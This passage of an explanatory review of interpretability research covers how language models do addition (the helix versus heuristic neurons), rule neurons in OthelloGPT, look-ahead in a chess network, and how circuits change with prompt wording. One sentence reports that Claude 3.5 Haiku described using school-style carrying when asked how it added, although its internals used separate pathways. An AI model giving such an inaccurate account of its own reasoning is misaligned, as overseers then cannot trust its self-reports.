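The MLP blocks divide into two stages at about layer 19. From layer 14 to layer 18, their outputs look more and more like the helix for a + b, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of their effect goes directly to the logits. The important neurons in the earlier blocks depend mainly on a and b separately, while those in the later blocks depend mainly on a + b.

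To connect the helix to single neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 of them, about 1% of the total. With all the other neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then described the input to each neuron's nonlinear function as a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept roughly 75% of the performance.

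This is the best evidence that the rules are an artefact of looking at one neuron at a time. Plots that seem to show thousands of separate preferences follow one kind of formula, and the bag of heuristics had no such shared formula. But the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 for the whole set, whereas a single clock speed was enough for most neurons in the modular-addition network. The formula also doesn't account for a quarter of the performance. On the output side, the neurons favour answers at regular intervals, but simple waves don't describe their preferences well.

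The largest gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the standard trigonometric identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), but they couldn't isolate that computation. It is hard to find because no simple neuron can do it alone. The input to a neuron in GPT-J's first adding layer is a part that depends on a plus a part that depends on b. The neuron's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it fires on both of the first two, it must also fire on at least one of the others, so it can't pick out sums of exactly 5. The computation must be spread across many neurons, and the Pizza algorithm shows that this could be done in more than one way.

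### Turning a wave into a rule

A neuron that responds to a wave can look as if it follows a range rule. Suppose its input depends on the answer s as cos(2π(s − 165)/100) and it fires when this value exceeds 0.58. The wave peaks at 165, falls to 0.588 at 150 and 180, and is down to 0.536 at 149 and 181, so near this peak the neuron fires only for answers from 150 to 180. On a plot limited to answers above 100, this looks exactly like the rule "the result is between 150 and 180".

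But the wave repeats every 100 numbers, so the neuron must also fire for answers from 50 to 80, and from 250 to 280 if answers go that high. This repetition can distinguish a wave from a rule. On the subtractions that Nikankin and colleagues used, only a third of this neuron's strongest activations would fall between 150 and 180. Their procedure required a share of 0.6, so the neuron would fail unless its output vector favoured answers in that one band.

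A neuron that passes must therefore combine the wave with something else. A second wave with a period of 200, centred on 165, would be enough, because it equals −1 at 65 and 265 and so cancels the shorter wave's peaks there. This is plausible because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 200 was a common period in the answers that GPT-J's late neurons promote. But allowing a neuron to combine more waves lets the wave account fit more shapes, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for it.

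Rules about remainders are often easier to translate into the helix's waves. A wave with period 2 is 1 for even answers and −1 for odd ones, and a wave with period 5 can peak at any chosen remainder after division by 5. The rule for multiples of 8 is an exception, because no wave in the helix peaks at exactly those numbers.

### Mistakes in steps of ten

The helix also predicts which mistakes a model should make. Suppose the model is adding 85 and 73, and each candidate answer gets a score from four cosines, all centred on the right answer, 158.

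| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 157 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 156 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 148 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores nearly as high as the correct one, while an answer that is off by 1 scores far lower. The circles can't distinguish 58 from 158, so telling them apart requires the straight line or a longer wave.

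GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency with numbers up to 260. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of mistakes by GPT-J, 73% by Microsoft's small model Phi-2, 87% by Google's PaLM-2, and 100% by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

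Forgetting to carry makes an answer 10 too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether this explained why GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low. If it did, these errors should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They attribute the errors to the final logits, which repeat every 10 numbers and slope downwards, favouring smaller answers.

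Even so, methods other than the helix could produce the same mistakes. Any method that works out the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer will tend to be wrong by multiples of 10. In the invented bag of heuristics for 226 − 68, for example, the wrong answer 168 fit one fewer rule than the correct answer, 158, because it broke the rule about the tens digit.

Experiments on model internals give stronger evidence for such a separation. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition until it got 99.7% of new sums right, then filtered waves out of its components' outputs. Removing the long waves, with periods above about 10, from the MLP blocks cut accuracy to 35.9% and produced errors of 10, 50 and 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4% and produced errors smaller than 6. Removing long waves from the attention layers or short waves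 from the MLP blocks did almost no harm.

They also trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights. This model developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A small GPT-2 trained the same way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when the researchers gave it number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text. So the waves come from general language training, and a model that has them can learn to add more precisely.

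### Digits and parallel pathways

Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, which may also be the order behind the rules. The groups for addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons.

The digit and wave descriptions overlap. A number's place on the period-10 circle is its units digit, so a units group could consist of neurons that use the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The tens digit is harder to read from a wave, because 49 and 50 are neighbours on the period-100 circle but have different tens digits. A circuit that handles only the tens digit therefore needs a sharper change between 49 and 50 than one long wave provides. This fits the results in Llama 3 8B and 70B, where swapping the tens group changed the answer as intended less often than swapping the other groups. But in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute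 for AI, swapping the tens group worked best for addition, at 54%. In Llama 3 70B, the success rates for addition were only 15% to 33.5%, so the evidence for separate digit circuits is weaker in that larger model.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to split addition between two pathways. Baeumel and colleagues describe earlier work that found one pathway for the answer's rough size and another for its units digit. That work used learned features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's activations, instead of neurons. For 36 + 59, the approximate pathway gives a sum near 92. The exact pathway works like a table of single-digit sums, where a final 6 and a final 9 give a final 5, and the answer that best fits both results is 95.

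Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the units digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. Some of the features are also hard to describe as waves, such as those for answers that begin with 9 or 95. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

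Claude's two pathways resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2 XL, but this doesn't show which description is more basic. A feature for "near 92" could be part of a long wave, or the wave could be what an analyst sees after averaging over many such features.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Up to this point, the two sides had mostly studied different models, with the best evidence for the helix coming from GPT-J and the best evidence for the rules from Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and thought Llama probably used modified algorithms. One possible reason is that its neurons are gated, meaning each multiplies two weighted sums together. They also noted that some neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study had patterns unlike any they had seen in GPT-J.

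Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, then found waves in single neurons of Llama3.1-8B. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and so could have used a 12-month clock.

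They showed this by patching between tasks. Copying the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying from a question about August into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, which is the kind of error the helix's circles would cause by themselves. When the model got a months question wrong, patching still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

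The adding happens largely in the MLP block of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, whose output vectors overlap most with the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero left it at 86%. Most of the new mistakes in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the search had missed some neurons with long periods.

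The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, each neuron's output is an arrow on a circle, with a length that depends on its activation, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the answer is 22, so the period-10 cluster points at 2 and the period-2 cluster points at "even". In the larger clusters, several neurons together determine the direction, so a plot of any one of them would not show it.

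For the period-2 cluster, the wave and rule descriptions are almost the same. The cluster has two neurons, one of which fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. Nikankin and colleagues would call that a modulo rule, and Feucht and colleagues call it a wave with period 2. Removing both neurons shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as either description predicts.

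This finding also helps with two earlier problems. Nikankin and colleagues' account didn't explain how a neuron in layer 24 could have information about the answer, and an adding step in layer 18 would supply it. Gated neurons could also carry out the missing third step of the Clock, because the trigonometric identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a gated neuron can multiply. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number of steps. On plain addition, though, all 28 mix the two inputs, so the model's use of the identities remains a plausible guess.

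This mechanism replaces only part of the bag of heuristics. It briefly describes one important step, which is the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. It doesn't cover the later layers, which contain many of the 3,200 heuristic neurons and turn the sum into a token. Even in layer 18, the waves may not be the whole signal, since Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times stronger than normal to steer the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats the mechanism as a truly general algorithm but also as "an interacting plurality" of parts. That seems fair, because the mechanism is much more orderly than a bag of heuristics but also gets its answer by combining several partial results.

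### Waves without a use, and a code without waves

Finding waves in a model is weak evidence about how it calculates. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, including types much older than the transformer. They found the same waves without any model when they counted how often each number occurs in a large body of text.

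They proved that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a remainder with a linear probe. For example, suppose a model represents every number below 100 by the sum of its two digits. Numbers that end in 8 then have an average value 1 higher than numbers that end in 7, so the code contains a wave with period 10. But 8, 17 and 26 all have the value 8, so the rest of the model can't recover their last digits from the code.

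Real networks can also have a period-10 wave in their number vectors without a probe being able to read the last digit from them. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's number vectors and about 0 on the LSTM's, although the LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave. This doesn't undermine the findings about the helix and the 28 neurons, because the researchers changed the waves or removed the neurons and saw the answers change. The claim about GPT-4 and the other closed models has no such support, since it rests only on their mistakes.

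A model can also have an orderly number code that is mostly not wave-like. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They trained a search procedure to find 22 directions in the residual stream along which swapping the values between two prompts also swaps the answers. This worked in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of that effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

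Gemma still uses a shared code across different ways of reaching a number. Juan and colleagues gave the model sums and subtractions both as text and as pictures of text. Reusing one format's directions in the other recovered on average 53% of the effect for the same operation, and rotating and rescaling the directions first raised this to 91%. Numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both formats, but in different coordinates.

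Part of this code also holds digits the model hasn't written yet. Of the 22 directions, 13 don't directly affect the next digit. If the answer is 52 and a researcher swaps in the values for 57 along those 13, the model still writes "5" first. In 77.6% of such swaps, it then wrote the second digit of the swapped-in number. This is strong evidence for a common representation of number, but a helix describes little of it. Juan and colleagues also studied directions instead of neurons, so we don't yet know what rules Gemma's neurons would appear to follow.

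## Rule collections and look-ahead outside arithmetic

Arithmetic could be a special case. Board games allow a cleaner test because researchers know the exact rules and can generate as many examples as they need.

### A board assembled from local rules

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far, so it is not given the board or the rules.

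The network tracks the board anyway. From the end of layer 4, a linear probe can classify a square as empty, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" with over 99% accuracy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that editing the activations along the probe's directions also changes the predicted moves. The network therefore does the task in two stages, working out the board and then the legal moves, and a programmer would write one short routine for each.

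A 2024 project found something less tidy in the first stage. For its case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the researcher picked a moment when the network's representation of square C4 went from undecided in layer 0 to "theirs" in layer 1. Splitting this change into contributions led to neuron 421 in layer 1, which seems to follow this rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

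The four squares form a line starting at the edge of the board. A disc on A4 often traps its neighbours, which then belong to the player who has just moved. But the rule is a shortcut, since it leaves out who owned B4 and C4 before the move and whether a disc of the right colour closes the line.

In a sample of 50 games, the neuron fired every time someone played A4, except in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty. In five of those six, B4 was the empty square, and a neuron in layer 0 fired and suppressed the rule. In seven other games the neuron fired but the rule gave the wrong result, because B4 or C4 should have been "mine". The board representation in those games became correct by layer 4 at the latest.

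These misfires are good evidence that the neuron follows a rule of thumb, because a general procedure for flipping discs would not make them. But the rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change that led the researcher to it, and the case study measured the neuron's contributions without ablating it. The project's best guess was that the model computes the board state by combining many such rules. Its members could not rule out that the model also uses a single succinct algorithm, and a search for interpretable neurons could easily miss an algorithm spread across many neurons that are hard to interpret.

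### Better evidence for the second stage

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-predicted neurons with their trees' outputs kept the network's accuracy high, while removing the neurons or fixing them at their averages made accuracy drop sharply. This test, in which the written rule has to replace the neuron, is more demanding than any applied to the arithmetic neurons.

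Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move to H3 might be legal because of a diagonal line or because of a row. For each square, they removed the neurons that respond to one pattern, then compared positions containing that pattern with control positions containing a different one. Outside the centre of the board, the legal move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the targeted positions and 8% of the controls. The rules clearly matter, but in most targeted positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, and the researchers infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

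The evidence for the first stage is weaker. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) matched neurons to rules for flipping discs, each defined by a direction, a number of discs and the square at the end of the line. For each move, Maar kept the MLP neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activation of every other MLP neuron with its average. If the neurons flip discs by these rules, the ones kept should be enough. Keeping them worked no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. Maar calls this mild evidence against interpretable single-neuron rules, but warns that the test covered one specific set of rules and that the code may contain a bug.

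Maar also found a more uniform mechanism in the attention heads, which copy each square's colour from earlier moves and give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This description matched the colours in the real attention output 82% of the time, excluding empty squares. So the model may compute the board partly by general copying and partly by local corrections, and single neurons may be the wrong place to look for some of those corrections.

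A collection of imperfect rules should also produce some errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. Its top choice is still almost always legal, with an error rate of 0.007% in Maar's sample. A short, correct program would never allow an illegal move, but a trained network could implement a clean algorithm with some noise, so these errors are only weak evidence against one.

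### Sixty moves in eight layers

Readers of the 2024 project argued that such rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. Which discs a move flips depends on who owns the nearby discs, and that depends on earlier flips. A person solves this by updating the board after every move, up to 60 times in sequence, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers.

The network also can't simply reuse its earlier boards. Suppose it finishes the board for move 20 at the end of layer 5. At move 21, an attention head in layer 5 can read only what the first four layers computed at move 20. The finished board can't be read until layer 6, but by then the board for move 21 should already be complete. The network therefore has to work from half-finished boards, and rules that are usually right and can be corrected later are well suited to this.

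The same argument explains why the A4 rule applies to only one part of the board. The network must check every line in a single forward pass, so it needs many copies of the check even if one short recipe could generate them all. This argument is plausible but informal. It explains why the obvious step-by-step procedure doesn't fit, but doesn't prove that no other compact procedure would.

### Looking ahead in chess

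Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, to test whether it considers future moves within one forward pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives the current board and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

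They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. To exclude positions that simple pattern recognition could solve, they dropped every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela got right. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

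The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

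Head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. One of its attention weights connects the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting this weight alone to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

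This is good evidence that the network computes future moves and uses them. It doesn't show how the network does this, or how often it does so in ordinary positions. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were faint that far ahead. When two first moves were about equally good, disrupting the later part of one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. But the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece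 that just moved, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer is more active in lines without checkmate. Cruz could not tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, the network doesn't seem to use one procedure for every position.

Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the late layers favoured safer moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations to put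 less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target does not explain the network's preference for safety. That preference is probably a habit that works in most games and fails in rare positions. A network can therefore choose its move using both a working look-ahead mechanism and a set of heuristics.

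### Facts that have to be memorised

Recalling a fact is a different kind of task, because there may be no underlying rule to learn. In 2023, interpretability researchers studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name, and the next few MLP blocks turn the name into a vector that contains the athlete's sport. A version of the model reduced to five MLP blocks still got 86% of a filtered set right.

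The team tried to explain this lookup neuron by neuron but largely failed, and could not trace it to particular neurons or even to a single layer. Cutting the connections between the blocks broke the lookup, so the blocks were not all doing the same job in parallel. The team recommended treating these layers as a lookup table and studying their output vectors.

This result is evidence against a clean algorithm, but it doesn't support a collection of readable rules either. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, whereas nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. A full explanation of the lookup may therefore be almost as long as the list of facts.

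Later steps in factual recall are easier to describe. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add to the right answer's score. One might raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum and another the scores of countries, so Italy's score is raised by both. As in arithmetic, the answer comes from adding up partial contributions.

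### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a model's behaviour instead of its neurons. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, using only a small set of examples because a model that had learned Newton's law should need few. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and differed across subsets of the data.

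Their more general test fine-tunes a model many times on small, artificial tasks in which the correct output depends only on the underlying state, such as the position on an Othello board. It then measures two things:

respecting state = how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction

distinguishing state = how often two inputs with different states get different predictions

Both are necessary, because a model that always gives the same output would score perfectly on the first. In Othello, the models tended to generalise by which moves were legal next, so they treated different boards with the same legal moves as similar. A probe can read the full board from OthelloGPT, but a model evidently doesn't have to use everything it represents when it learns something new.

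The orbit experiment is weaker evidence about how the model makes its original predictions. Kepler described orbits as ellipses without a theory of force, so a model that had learned his compact description might fail a test on forces. Vafa and colleagues show that the model didn't acquire a reusable version of Newton's law, but it could still predict orbits either with many rules or with a regular procedure other than Newton's law.

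### Which tasks favour rules

Local rules suit cases where a few nearby features determine part of the answer, as a single line of discs does in Othello. A lookup suits memorised facts because they can't be compressed much. In the chess puzzles, however, a sacrifice looks bad until one considers the moves that follow, so a network that could only evaluate the current position would often miss it.

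Leela also has a fixed number of layers and still looks ahead, so limited depth can't be the whole explanation. Depth may limit how many steps a network can chain together, which would fit the faint signal at the seventh move.

Leela and OthelloGPT differ in several ways at once. Leela receives the board as input, while OthelloGPT has to reconstruct it. Leela was trained on the results of a search, and OthelloGPT on random moves that required no planning. Researchers also examined squares and attention heads in Leela but mostly neurons in OthelloGPT, so Leela may contain many local rules that these experiments weren't designed to find.

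A comparison of two Othello models suggests that the training data matter as well as the task. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. This version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

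## How circuits change with the wording of a prompt

Different wordings can give a language model the same task, just as different openings can lead to the same Othello board. A clean task algorithm would handle every wording in the same way.

### A prompt that should break the algorithm

The three steps proposed for the John-and-Mary task (find the names, cross out any that appears twice, say the remaining one) don't depend on wording. But they should fail if both names appear twice, because no name is then left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave GPT-2 small prompts of this kind, in which the remark "Mary was happy" comes before the clause about John giving a drink. In another set, "Mary" appeared three times. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary":

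| "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still gave "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability when both names appeared twice. Most heads in the circuit also kept their roles, attending to nearly the same words as before.

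The original circuit did better than the full model on these prompts, which counts against it, since a circuit should reproduce the model's weaknesses too. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition get their input only from the second "John". The test replaces all other inputs with averages, so these heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, which is what makes the prompts hard.

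They then searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt. All 26 heads mattered again, and no new name movers appeared. The 110 original connections remained, and the second "Mary" added 10 more, as did the third. This is good evidence that the model reuses its parts, although the new circuits reproduce only about 77% of the model's preference. The three steps are wrong as stated, because the model detects both repetitions and still usually picks the right name. How it chooses is partly unexplained. One head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model did better when "Mary" came first.

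### How an automated search can merge two circuits

Wang and colleagues found the original circuit by hand, but most recent studies search automatically. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections between components, and patching each one on every prompt would take too long. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the results instead:

score = (activation on the clean prompt − activation on the corrupted prompt) × gradient

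The gradient is how much the output changes per unit change in activation, and one backward pass through the network gives it for all connections. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Researchers then average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections whose averages have the largest absolute values.

In a hypothetical example of what the averaging can hide, half the prompts use one wording, half use another, and the search keeps two connections.

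| Connection | Score in wording 1 | Score in wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The search keeps connections A and B, although no prompt relies on both, and drops C, which every prompt uses. The resulting circuit may still be faithful for both wordings because it contains the most important connection for each.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks when looking for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. The prompts for the other listed which object is in which box and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box D contains the". The circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box prompts. The circuit found on the box prompts alone had a faithfulness of 0.12 on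 addition and 0.60 on the box prompts. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 70% were in only one and 2% were in neither. A circuit's high faithfulness on a set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model handles them all in the same way.

They next compared variants of a single task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 had circuits that both worked on the other variant's prompts, 86 had only one circuit that did, and 7 had none. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other, so the 7 pairs are the clearest cases of separate mechanisms. The boxes task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object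 scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

The number of connections two circuits shared was a poor predictor of whether one could replace the other. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit could replace the other, 0.55 for pairs in which only one could, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither could.

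### Circuits for single prompts

Tracing each prompt separately avoids merging different circuits through averaging. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. The method starts from a head that affects the answer and finds what makes that head attend to a particular word. The head's query and key weights respond to certain directions in the residual stream, so the method splits every earlier component's output along those directions. It then removes the most influential pieces, one by one, until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

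Researchers traced circuits for John-and-Mary prompts in 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second, and other differences in wording hardly mattered. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed finer differences in wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". So even two small models of similar size differ in which changes to a prompt affect their circuits.

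The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many signals, but an important name mover, head 9 in layer 9, receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to locate the name. When the right name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check.

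This is consistent with the finding that all 26 heads were reused. Nainani and colleagues counted heads and connections, while Franco and colleagues also counted the direction that each connection uses, so the same heads can form two different circuits. We should also expect some difference in signals, because the heads pass on information about the names' positions, which change with the name order. The two circuits may still carry out the same computation.

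The same pattern appeared across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared components but often used different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit similarity and syntactic similarity was 0.83, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

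### Thirty templates for one rule of grammar

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports the lowest overlaps. The paper tests whether a model continues a phrase with a singular or a plural verb, using 15 sentence templates, each with a singular and a plural version. It finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compares every pair. In GPT-2 small, the templates fall into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups.

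A circuit from one template can even favour the wrong answer in another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was tested on "The teachers the parent", where the next verb should be singular. The full model favoured singular verbs by 0.12 in probability, but with only that circuit running, it favoured plural verbs by 0.22. The second template's circuit worked fairly well on the first, favouring the right verb form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. The two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, which is low but about ten times the overlap expected between two random circuits of their size.

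But the templates differ in more than wording. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its number is available where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to bring the noun's number from the start of the sentence. People apply the same grammatical rule in both cases, but a transformer needs an extra step in the second. That step alone might produce two groups of circuits with little in common.

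Wu and colleagues argue that because there is no limit to the number of possible templates, a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and researchers can't be sure how changing a known circuit will affect prompts with a new template. The second point is well supported, for example by the failed transfer. The first doesn't follow from the number of templates alone, because an unlimited number of templates could share a few circuits. In GPT-2 small, 30 templates fell into two groups. But researchers lack a way to tell in advance which group a new template will belong to.

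Sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to be zero, produces smaller circuits, so it might also push a model to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with sparse models from earlier work on two coding tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". The sparse model closest to an ordinary model in overall performance had 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On quotation marks, its average overlap between templates was 0.31, compared with 0.37 in the ordinary model. On the other task, the average overlap was 0.39 in both models.

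Among the sparse models, having fewer nonzero weights raised the overlap between circuits for different templates, from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so each remaining part may just be used for more things. Sparse training therefore doesn't seem to merge the templates' circuits. The overlaps between templates are still far from zero, so the near-total separation in GPT-2 small doesn't occur in every model and task.

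### Noise from the sample and the scoring method

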